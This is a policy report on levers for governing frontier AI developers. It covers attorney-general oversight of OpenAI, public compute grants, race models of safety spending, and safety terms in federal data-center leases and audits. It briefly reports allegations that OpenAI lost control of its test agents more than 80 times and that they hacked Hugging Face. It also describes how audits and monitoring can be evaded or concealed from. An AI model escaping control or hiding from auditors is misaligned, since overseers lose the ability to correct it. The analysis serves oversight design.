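There is no public record of either state acting to enforce the 2025 terms. Both have instead used their general powers. California opened an investigation in September 2026 and soon served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware also served a subpoena, a year after approving the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

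In November, California sued the foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. The state brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies with no charitable history.

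Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that OpenAI is also accused of obstructing the investigation and answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. If the accusation is true, the regular meetings did not give the attorney general the information he wanted, even though the memorandum entitles him to "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. An explicit duty to report incidents within a few days would have been easier to enforce.

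### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk argued that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a profit-seeking business. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the foundation up to $150 billion, and asked the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given his money without conditions, so it had created no trust for him to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026).

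On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the judge accepted the verdict (Fortune, 2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had committed the breach Musk alleged. Musk had argued that the breach became complete, or at least apparent, only when Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the cap on profits. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

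The case shows that a donor can't rely much on a private lawsuit to hold a charity to its purpose. The attorneys general are better placed to do so, and California law gives its attorney general ten years to bring a claim over charitable assets. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) records that a coalition of more than 50 groups asked him during the trial to revisit the 2025 agreement in light of the evidence. He can't end the agreement alone, because termination requires the written consent of both sides, but he accepted the restructuring in reliance on OpenAI's information and reserved his other rights.

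### Plans for a stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). In September it ruled out a listing that year and gave safety as a reason (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). The listing plans have had no known effect on the attorneys general's safety terms.

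A stock market listing is not among the four changes that require 21 days' notice, unless it also transfers control or weakens the foundation's special shares. The foundation could sell ordinary shares to the public and still appoint every director, because that power does not depend on how many ordinary shares it owns. Public investors might still press directors for quicker releases, which would make the ban on weighing shareholders' interests more important than it is now. A listing would probably also require OpenAI to publish more about the contract underlying the committee's powers, which would benefit outsiders.

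### Bob Jones University and established public policy

The federal government could instead threaten the foundation's tax exemption. The leading precedent is *Bob Jones University v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. The university, a Christian institution in South Carolina, banned interracial dating and marriage among its students. In 1976 the IRS revoked its exemption, retroactive to 1970. The university paid $21 in unemployment tax for one employee and sued for a refund, and the government counterclaimed for about $490,000.

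The government won by eight votes to one. The Court reasoned that the public subsidizes charities because they benefit the public, so a charity's purpose must not conflict with established public policy. It also held that officials should find such a conflict only where there is "no doubt". The Court had no doubt about racial discrimination in schools, because it had condemned the practice since 1954, Congress had outlawed much of it in 1964, and successive presidents had acted against it. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but objected to letting the IRS decide which policies are fundamental. Justice William Rehnquist dissented because he thought Congress could deny the exemption to schools that discriminate by race but had not done so.

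This rule would be hard to apply to unsafe AI research. Congress has passed no law requiring frontier developers to test their models, and Duball notes that companies were adopting a self-regulatory framework from President Trump in the autumn of 2026. California has its own safety law, but one state's statute doesn't show agreement among all three branches of the federal government. Experts also disagree about which precautions are adequate, whereas the university's racial discrimination was obvious.

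Hacking is a stronger candidate because it has long been a federal crime, and the IRS denies exemption to organizations whose purpose is to break the law. But OpenAI did not set out to attack Hugging Face, and an accident during a test, even a negligent one, does not make lawbreaking a charity's purpose. The IRS would also have to attribute the company's conduct to the foundation, a separate legal entity whose own failing, if any, was poor supervision.

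Revoking the foundation's tax exemption would do little to make the company's models safer. The foundation has promised $25 billion for health and technical work on resilience to AI. If it raised that sum by selling shares that had cost it almost nothing, losing the exemption could add about $5.25 billion in tax, which the foundation would owe rather than the company. The foundation's remaining assets would still be subject to state charity law.

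Congress could avoid the uncertainty of *Bob Jones* by writing a safety condition into section 501(c)(3), but among leading developers the condition would apply only to OpenAI. Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI have no charitable parent.

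## Publicly funded computing for AI researchers

Unlike a tax credit, a compute grant requires an application that someone reviews before the work starts, and the operator of the computers can close a user's account at any time. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing is an unusually good policy tool because its owner can measure it and exclude people from it, which is much harder with data, algorithms or trained models.

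### How the American program chooses its users

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started as a pilot in 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order, but the pilot kept running, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which coordinates the program, counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners so far. NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up a permanent operations center (SDSC, 2026).

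The NAIRR Pilot gives computing time but no money for salaries or other research costs. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, universities, nonprofits and government bodies can apply, as can startups and small businesses that hold federal grants. Dahan (2026) describes the procedure in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*. An applicant explains the project in no more than about three pages, and at least two reviewers judge it on six criteria: fit with the program's focus areas, readiness, feasibility, need for the computing, the team's experience, and a justified estimate of the amount. None of these criteria concerns harm the research might do. A committee with members from every supplier of computing then matches the project to a machine. The applicant receives a decision within three months and must use any computing time awarded within twelve.

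Federally supported systems are modest by industry standards. Dahan's list of them includes a total of 1,360 Nvidia H100s and closely related chips at five sites, along with older and more specialized hardware.

### What users agree to

Security arrangements differ among NAIRR suppliers. ACCESS, an NSF program that allocates many university supercomputers, including some in NAIRR, requires users to accept its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) when they register and again every year. Other terms appear in the NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals (2024) and in Dahan's summary of the current rules.

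| Subject | Term | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | No use "for financial gain nor any unlawful purpose" | ACCESS |
| Security | Users must "immediately report any known or suspected security breach" | ACCESS |
| Purpose | Only "work consistent with the stated allocation request goals" | ACCESS |
| Publication | "All project results must be open and publishable" | NAIRR Pilot, 2024 |
| Publication | "Research products must be made openly available" | Dahan |
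| Safety | Priority for "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", but no required tests | NAIRR Pilot, 2024 |
| Penalty | Possible loss of access, and a report to the authorities if a user breaks the law | ACCESS |

These rules mostly govern how users share a computer. They prohibit mining cryptocurrency or breaking into another account, but not lawfully training a model with a dangerous ability and putting its weights online. The publication rule might even require the researcher to release the weights. The 2024 call directs anyone who expects commercially valuable results to suppliers that can accommodate them, but offers no similar option for results that are hazardous to publish.

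A bill before Congress, the CREATE AI Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 2385*, 2025), would make NAIRR permanent and add a safety review. As introduced, it would require a review of applications and audits of the research itself on "privacy, ethics, safety, security, and trustworthiness". It would also require minimum security rules for all users, based on the government's Cybersecurity Framework, with stricter tiers for greater risks. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in June 2026 and described its main amendment as making conforming and technical changes. Senators of both parties reintroduced their own version in April, and its aims include safety and reliability, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026).

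Such a review need not cost much. The pilot has made roughly 300 awards a year. If it received three applications for each award and a safety reviewer spent two hours on each application, the work would take about 1,800 hours a year, or one full-time job. Audits of finished research would take longer, and the bill lets the program's managers decide how many to conduct and how thorough they should be.

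### Programs in Britain, the EU, Japan and India

Britain's AI Research Resource also serves mainly researchers, but it provided for safety more explicitly from the start. When the government announced the resource's largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, in 2023, it promised priority access for the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the state body that tests advanced models.

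The other programs are aimed more at companies. The European Union's AI factories offer startups and small firms free use of public supercomputers. Its planned gigafactories would be partly private and would each hold about 100,000 advanced chips, more than seventy times the number of H100-class chips on Dahan's list. GENIAC, which Japan's economy ministry launched in 2024, helps companies pay for the computing to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. India's national AI mission rents chips to startups and researchers at subsidized prices.

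A condition on how developers test their models would be more relevant to GENIAC or a gigafactory than to NAIRR, because companies use the first two to train models they intend to sell. The operator could also hand out the computing in stages. For example, a developer awarded a million chip-hours in four equal parts might have to submit test results before receiving each new part. If it failed to do so after the second, it would lose half of the award while the model was still in training. A tax audit would come too late to withdraw support during training. The developer could still finish the run on rented chips, so the strength of the threat depends on the size of the discount, which European subsidy law limits.

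### Which recipients do extra research

Nobody has measured how much AI research these programs add. NSF says the NAIRR partnership enabled work that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue", which is plausible, but NSF is judging its own program.

Publicly funded computing probably adds the most research when it goes to academics. Suppose a university group receives computing worth $200,000, and without it would have spent $20,000 of its own grant on cloud time. The award then adds $180,000 of computing, or 90 cents per public dollar. The same award to a company that had already budgeted $200,000 for the work would add nothing unless the company spent its savings on more research. Startups fall in between. One that has just raised $50 million would have bought the computing anyway, while one that investors have turned down might not have trained a model at all. Similarly,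 the OECD found that tax relief adds more research at small firms than at large ones.

Two of NAIRR's rules help limit windfalls. Reviewers ask whether the applicant needs the computing, and the openness requirement deters companies that could pay for their own, because they usually value keeping their methods secret more than free computing. A program for commercial developers can hardly require full publication, so it lacks this deterrent.

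A badly designed condition does more harm when researchers depend on public computing. Academics with no other source will accept almost any terms, even if compliance takes a month away from a small team's research. This is a reason to scale the condition to the project. A student who fine-tunes a small model on medical images doesn't need the same security plan as a company training a general-purpose model.

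### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

Subsidized computing may affect safety through its price alone, before any condition applies. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager studied this in the 2023 paper that came up earlier in connection with safety credits. In their model each developer buys computing and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning the race, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster:

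performance = B × (computing spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance. A and B measure how efficiently the developer turns computing into safety and performance, respectively. The exponent α is the percentage by which safety rises when the developer uses 1% more computing for it, and β is the same figure for performance. The parameter θ is roughly the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1% and safety computing stays the same.

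A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody wins anything and every developer bears a cost. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety exactly when

θ > α/β.

This is because multiplying both kinds of computing by *c* changes a developer's safety by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ). When θ exceeds α/β, the exponent is negative, so scaling up the same project makes it more dangerous.

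If α = β = 0.5, performance grows with the square root of the computing used for it, and the threshold for θ is 1. Suppose that two developers each start with safety of 9, and that cheap chips let them quadruple their computing for performance and for safety. Performance doubles. Safety would also double if performance had no effect on it, but at θ = 2 the doubled performance divides that doubled safety by four, leaving it at half its original value. In the table, each developer can cause a disaster independently of the other.

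| θ | Safety of each developer after the increase | Chance that neither causes a disaster (81% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 12.7 | 86% |
| 1 | 9 | 81% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 67% |

At θ = 2, a developer could in principle offset a fourfold increase in performance computing by using sixteen times as much safety computing, but a company in a race has little reason to buy that much. The table holds the split between the two uses fixed, but Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when they let developers choose both the split and the total.

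Whether public computing helps or harms on this account depends on θ, which they did not estimate. They point to language models whose helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew, which would favor cheap computing, but acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety scales than on how performance does. In markets where customers insist on safety, as with self-driving cars, θ might be low or even negative. It is likely to be higher for dangers that customers never notice, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack on someone else.

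### Subsidizing a single developer

Public programs rarely lower the price of computing for everyone at once. If only one developer gets a discount, a modest one can reduce safety for the reasons just given. An enormous enough discount pushes the chance of a safe outcome toward 100%, because rivals become practically unable to compete and the favored developer can stop worrying about performance and spend freely on safety. But this amounts to the government choosing a monopolist, which few governments would want to do or could afford.

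For a smaller subsidy, the choice of recipient matters. Jensen and colleagues simulated two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and let the subsidized one buy chips at half price. When better performance made safety moderately harder to achieve, subsidizing the more productive developer was best, because subsidizing the other narrowed the gap between them and led both to cut corners on safety. When the tradeoff was severe, the best policy was no subsidy. Subsidizing the less productive developer was preferable only when the tradeoff was weak and either developer could cause a disaster.

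This is awkward for governments that subsidize national developers to catch up with the American leaders. A company that remains far behind hardly affects the race, so the harm would be small, but it would grow as the company caught up.

The earlier finding in favor of subsidizing a much more careful developer also depends on why that developer is careful. It holds when only the winner can cause a disaster and the careful developer believes that safety is much harder to achieve than its rival believes. When the developer was careful because it expected a disaster to harm it more, helping the less worried rival was often better. The rival then had less need to cut corners, while the careful developer cut few even without help. An official applying these results would need to know why a company is cautious as well as its record.

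The model also has a fixed set of developers, a prize that is the same however capable the winning system is, and a single round in which each developer chooses with full knowledge of the others. Its subsidies carry no conditions. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically at a range of values but did not prove them. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit is "probably much better". The model contains no audits, so this supports conditional compute grants only as a conjecture.

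### More firms in the race

Cheap public computing may also bring in new developers, a possibility that Jensen's model excludes. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build AGI. In the model, when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

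Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms exceeds a critical level. Below that level, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they expect to lose from it but race anyway, since a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them just as much. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because they can then pursue both speed and safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

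For Jensen and colleagues, the effect of cheap computing depends on how fast safety becomes harder as systems improve, whereas in the Chicago paper it depends on the structure of the market. Neither quantity is known. Heavy private investment isn't evidence of which side of the critical number the industry is on, because firms invest on both sides.

The Chicago authors also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, partly because it could lead private firms to be more cautious. A government with its own gigafactory could attempt this, but it would have to keep the project cautious even if it fell behind, when political pressure to speed up would be greatest.

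In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competing firms may release products too early in order to be first, but may also enter the market too late because each would rather learn from a rival's experiments. In the second case, a subsidy that brought a firm in sooner could be useful.

A compute grant could require recipients to spend a minimum share of their computing on safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for such a rule. In its model, three developers each devote 5% of their computing to safety and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure borrowed from a scenario rather than estimated. Raising the share to 25% at all three lowers the chance to 53.6%, while setting the same limit for all three on the share of computing spent making models more capable lowers it to 4.1%. The larger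 safety share has so little effect because Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns, with five times the computing speeding up safety learning by only 62%. The gap would narrow under a more optimistic assumption, but a program that supplies a small part of a developer's computing couldn't impose either rule on the rest.

### The users who need conditions least

If the main concern is catastrophe, NAIRR looks like a poor place for safety conditions because frontier developers buy or rent their own chips. Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) put the pilot's budget at $140 million, about 0.02% of what Goldman Sachs expects American companies to spend on AI in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic take part in the program by donating access to their models, so a rule for its users would mostly bind professors and graduate students.

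The objection is largely right about general-purpose models but weaker for specialized ones. Sastry and colleagues note that a policy covering only large clusters would miss narrow models that have dangerous capabilities but need little computing. A biology model trained on a university machine could be one of these, and a review of applications might be the only time anyone outside the project considers the danger.

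Supporters can also argue that conditions build habits. Many students who use public machines will later work at AI companies, and may continue to test models and report security problems there. This is reasonable but untested, and a yearly click-through form is unlikely to build habits. A better argument is that academics can use public machines to develop safety tools for others. Dahan gives the benchmarking of existing models "for capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of what NAIRR is for. Once academics publish a test, CAISI and frontier developers can use it, even if those developers never use public computing.

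### Reserving computing for safety research

A program can also set aside some of its machines for safety research. This avoids the problem of reaching frontier developers, because it requires nothing of them. Expert reviewers see the research plan in advance, so it is harder to relabel other work as safety research than under a safety tax credit.

NAIRR had a priority of this kind but has weakened it. The first call in 2024 emphasized testing AI systems, making them easier to interpret, protecting them from attack and aligning them with "societal values". Other subjects, including healthcare and the environment, came second. By January 2026 there were six focus areas. One covered interpretability, security and trust, along with methods for scientific discovery, and the rest covered subjects such as automation, simulation and workforce training. The change required no legislation because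 no law had set the original priority.

H.R. 2385 would reserve "a significant percentage" of the annual computing for projects on a list of topics, but it does not define "significant". The topics include safety and security, but also privacy, ethics and anything else that shows a project to be in the public interest, which might cover a study of cancer scans. Projects on these topics would also have priority when demand exceeds supply.

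Reserving computing for safety projects changes which research gets done only if the reserved share exceeds what those projects would have won anyway. If they already receive 15% of the computing, reserving 10% has no effect, while reserving 30% doubles their share if enough good proposals arrive. Because the pilot pays no salaries, part of a larger reservation might go unused unless another agency funded more safety researchers.

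Computing alone doesn't let academics study the most capable models, whose weights are private. NAIRR offers credits for Anthropic's and OpenAI's services, but on terms that may discourage critical work. Suppliers sit on the committee that matches projects with resources, and only applicants who request government machines alone can ask to be hidden from private partners. A researcher who wants a developer's credits to expose flaws in its model may therefore have to show it the plan first. The program could buy the credits and distribute them itself, which would cost more but remove the conflict of interest.

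Even successful safety research may not stop firms from racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each choose any pace from a full pause to top speed. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, meaning neither firm gains by departing from what the other expects. Faster progress on safety changes the range of danger levels at which both are stable, but racing remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the technology can.

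### Public money and the cloud companies

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told Marketplace that NAIRR would probably send taxpayers' money to the companies that already dominate AI. The original $2.6 billion plan for a full program relied on contracts with cloud providers, of which Google, Amazon and Microsoft are by far the largest. The money would also reach Nvidia through these providers. Myers West added that companies often limited the kinds of research their free offers in the pilot would support.

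The criticism applies more to the plan than to the pilot, because universities run many of the pilot's machines and the companies donate much of the rest. Donors can stop giving, however, and in January 2026 Dahan listed the offers from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's cloud service as "on pause". A public program that owned its computers would depend less on such decisions, though it would still have to buy the chips. H.R. 2385 allows both public machines and commercial clouds but does not specify how much of each to use.

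If the government pays cloud companies, it can write terms into the contracts. It could require a provider that also develops frontier models to meet a security standard for its model weights, or to let independent researchers test its models without approving their plans. A provider would weigh those terms against a contract worth perhaps a few hundred million dollars a year. The largest technology companies already claim billions of dollars in research credits without accepting any safety terms, so the cloud contracts would more easily get researchers access than change how a frontier developer works.

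## Federal land for AI data centers and the safety terms of January 2025

Public computing programs mostly serve academics, but federal land is useful to frontier developers, which need large sites with a lot of power. On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden ordered two departments to lease land for AI data centers and include safety terms in the leases. None of the other federal support described so far has come with terms on how a frontier developer tests its models.

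According to the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), Executive Order 14141 directed the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three federal sites each. Tenants were to start building by January 2026 and run at full capacity by the end of 2027. The order covered only data centers that could train a model roughly as good as the best of its day. Officials would therefore not have had to separate AI research from a company's other work, which a conditional tax credit would require.

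### A benefit measured in months

Tenants would have paid fair market value for the land, along with the cost of environmental reviews, new power lines and the eventual removal of the buildings. The government offered good sites and fast permitting rather than cash. The departments were to favor land near high-voltage lines and aim to have every permit in place by the end of 2025.

If each month of operation were worth $100 million to a hypothetical developer, a federal site that let it open nine months sooner would be worth up to $900 million. But the order required tenants to obtain enough new clean power to cover their use hour by hour. If arranging that took six months longer than installing gas turbines, the benefit would shrink to $300 million, and the developer would weigh only that amount against the safety terms. A developer that turned down the lease over clean power would also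 have avoided the safety terms. Tenants also had to buy some American-made chips and plan to offer spare computing to startups, so the benefit had to outweigh several requirements besides safety.

Charging full rent avoided windfalls. If a tenant would have built the same data center on private land, taxpayers lost nothing by leasing it public land instead. But a developer with a good private site had little reason to accept any terms.

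### What the leases were to require

Section 4(h) of the order contained four terms on safety and security.

| Subject | What the lease was to require | What the order left open |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including for model weights | Which standards, a choice for the Commerce Department |
| Evaluation | Sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) on joint research and evaluations | Which tests, when, and what would follow a bad result |
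| National security | Take part in recurring assessments of models developed on the site | How often |
| Investors | Report who finances the site and its models, and limit the role of anyone the departments object to | How small a stake would count |

The agreement with the AI Safety Institute applied to models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", so it would have covered a model that a company trained elsewhere and only ran on federal land. But a tenant only had to cooperate with evaluations. The section did not make the lease depend on the results or require the tests to finish before a release. This made the term easy to accept, but it also meant that the government might learn of a danger and have no power under the lease to stop the model.

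Whoever owned or operated the data center had to sign the agreement. The order allowed one company to own the buildings and another to run them, and either might have rented computing power to a developer that had signed nothing. A state would face the same problem with a sales tax exemption, although the departments could have refused any bidder that did not bring its developer into the agreement.

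The departments also had some discretion to drop terms, because the order applied them only "to the extent consistent with their respective authorities" and with the public interest. That wording did not settle whether a president can impose such conditions without Congress.

Competition for the sites might have achieved more than the fixed terms. Bidders had to describe the training they planned and their security measures, and the departments were to consider safety, security and company governance when choosing a winner. A bidder that doesn't know what its rivals will offer has a reason to promise more than the minimum. However, the Federal Register text lists sixteen criteria without weighting them, so a bidder with better financing could have beaten one with better safety plans.

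### Evaluations and who runs them

A tenant could comply with an evaluation condition today by giving CAISI or a private tester access to its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI and its British counterpart have found problems before release that developers then fixed. The paper also finds that most outside evaluators get no more access than ordinary customers. It proposes audits in which independent experts use confidential information to check a company's claims, and defines four levels according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

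| Level | Length | Rough cost | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Careless practices, cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, major hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
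| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable, expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year, and thought the top two levels still needed research. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. Several contributors work at organizations that test AI models and would gain from a rule requiring audits.

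If these estimates are even roughly right, the fee hardly matters to a frontier developer. At the $20 million a day assumed earlier for a delayed release, a $1 million audit costs as much as 72 minutes of delay. But a level 2 audit takes months, and holding a model back for two months would cost the developer $1.2 billion. An agency could avoid most of that cost by having auditors work continuously inside the company, so they already know its systems when a new model is ready.

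A company can pass an audit without being safe. It may show the auditor its best-behaved model while a version with fewer safeguards runs in-house. It may give the model a new tool or loosen a filter after the audit. Two systems may each be harmless alone but dangerous when one passes its output to the other. The company may also defend its public product well but its training servers poorly. Brundage and colleagues call these "abstraction errors" because the audit's finding is true of the part the auditor examined but misleading about the company as a whole.

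The likelihood of the first error depends on who picks the sample. If a company has 20 versions of its models and one lacks the company's safeguards, an auditor who draws one at random has a 5% chance of examining the risky version, and an auditor who draws five has a 25% chance. If the company chooses the sample, the chance may be zero.

A lease's safety terms apply only to the models and work connected with the site, so a developer could avoid them by training its riskiest model elsewhere. An audit limited to released products would also have missed the internal tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

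Outsiders can't repeat an audit that relies on confidential information, but they can check several things if the company has to publish a summary. The summary should state who did the audit and who paid for it, its level and date, and which model versions it covered. At level 2, the auditor can repeat a sample of the company's own tests and use statistical signatures to confirm that customers are getting the model it examined. The paper's example of a typical level 1 conclusion is that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A reader needs to know that the search lasted three weeks and used only the access a company gives to software developers.

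Auditors whose income depends on a few large clients may also be lenient with them, as happened in accounting before Enron collapsed. As a simple remedy, a lease could make the tenant pay for the audit but let the department choose the auditor. The order already made tenants pay for environmental reviews that the government would carry out.

### Securing the model weights

A security condition can require a specific level on the five-level scale that the research institute RAND published in 2024. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop professional hackers making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 is enough to stop criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 is enough to stop the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 their top-priority ones. RAND judged that no developer could yet reach level 5, which would probably require help from national security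 agencies.

Executive Order 14141 did not specify a security level, and the strength of the condition would have depended almost entirely on that choice. A standard equivalent to level 2 would probably have changed little at the largest companies, which already employ professional security teams, while level 4 would have required redesigning the data center.

One useful measure is to limit how fast data can leave the servers. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. If the hardware let out no more than ten megabits per second, the copy would take about nine days, giving the guards a fair chance of noticing. The limit suits servers that send out mainly text, but it works much less well for training spread across several sites, which have to exchange huge amounts of data.

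Other measures include keeping fewer copies of the weights, vetting staff and requiring two people to approve any transfer. Much of the cost comes from slower work, which is harder to price than an audit. If tighter rules took up 2% of the time of 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, the company would lose $20 million worth of work a year, in addition to any spending on equipment.

A department could verify compliance by inspecting the site and hiring people to try to break in. The public would have to rely on a certificate giving the security level, the date and the tester's name, because publishing the details would help attackers. A failed break-in is also weak evidence that the site could keep out a foreign intelligence service, which has more time and money than a hired team. Theft is a real threat, since Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier companies that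 have had research-related secrets stolen.

An advantage of using federal land is that the government, as landlord, can reserve the right to enter and inspect. The order covered weights developed at the site or in the course of work there, so a tenant that trained a model on federal land and copied it to an ordinary data center would arguably still have had to protect it.

### Access for independent researchers

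Executive Order 14141 gave the AI Safety Institute and other parts of the government access, but provided nothing for university researchers or journalists who want to test a model on their own initiative. They often try to get around the model's safeguards, which a company's terms of service forbid. The company can respond by closing their accounts or suing.

The usual remedy is a safe harbor, a promise not to punish testing that researchers do in good faith and under agreed rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend narrow safe harbors for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice, so that the protection doesn't excuse negligence. A lease could require the tenant to publish such a promise. The tenant's permission would also help a researcher accused of hacking, because the criminal charge usually depends on whether the access was authorized. It wouldn't protect a researcher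 whose test reached a third party's computers.

Legal protection costs a company very little. Free use of the models costs more, but still not much. Giving 200 researchers $5,000 of credit each would cost $1 million at list prices, and the company would also need staff to read the reports and turn away criminals posing as researchers. Safe access to a model's inner workings is more expensive to arrange. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test a way of protecting both the model and the evaluator's tests, but so far only on small systems that customers do not use.

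This is the easiest of the three conditions for an outsider to verify, because the promise is public and a researcher who loses an account can complain publicly. A company could still undermine the condition by answering applications slowly, so a lease should require it to publish how many applications it receives, how many it approves and how long it takes to answer them.

### The order of July 2025

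President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, after 190 days and before any company had signed a lease under it. His replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Executive Order 14318, Federal Register, 2025), keeps the idea of building on federal land but drops the safety terms and the clean power rule.

The new order also directs the Commerce Department to start a financial support initiative, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. An AI data center that adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand qualifies, as do certain suppliers of chips and power equipment. The order contains no requirement to evaluate models, protect their weights or admit researchers. It mentions national security mainly as a limit on which existing funds agencies may offer and as one way for a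 project to qualify.

A safety condition would have more force under the second order than it had under the first. If a federal guarantee reduced the interest rate on a $10 billion loan by two percentage points, the borrower would save $200 million a year. The government could end that saving on a fixed date if the borrower failed an audit, but it can hardly take back the benefit of opening nine months early once the data center is running. Financial support also brings back the risk of windfalls, because many borrowers would build without it.

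### The Energy Department's sites

The day after the new order, the Energy Department named four of its sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee, for AI data centers. It later invited companies to propose projects.

A $100 billion data center campus will occupy a former uranium enrichment site in Paducah, Kentucky, according to Tamborrino's *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (2026). ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that the plan includes gas-fired power. In South Carolina, the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate for land at the Savannah River Site. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) describes a phased lease and two gigawatts of power plants on the site.

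At the Tennessee site, by contrast, the department is not accepting the proposals it asked for, Pounds writes in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge -- for now*. It promoted two locations at Oak Ridge in October 2025 but has since turned its attention to Kentucky and to a site in Ohio that was not among the original four.

Executive Order 14318 neither requires nor forbids the Department of Energy to include terms about AI models in these leases. The department has publicly emphasized the economic benefits. Its *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) presents the Kentucky project as a source of about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. Nuclear sites have guards and entry rules that may protect servers better than an ordinary business park would, but those rules don't require anyone to test a model.

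Amentum does not train frontier models, so it would have to pass any evaluation requirement on to whichever developer used the servers. A phased lease would make the requirement easier to enforce. The department could release land for the second phase only after the developer using the first phase had produced an audit, much as a computing program could hand out chip-hours in stages.

### Government testing without a subsidy

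Developers now take more safety measures without a subsidy than they did in January 2025, so a lease condition would also have to require more. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that by June 2026, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for government review, and the White House was pressing Meta to join them.

The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second program, which concerns hacking. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. By its own terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licenses. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive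 Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, its summary from the day of the signing, that developers would still control when they release their models.

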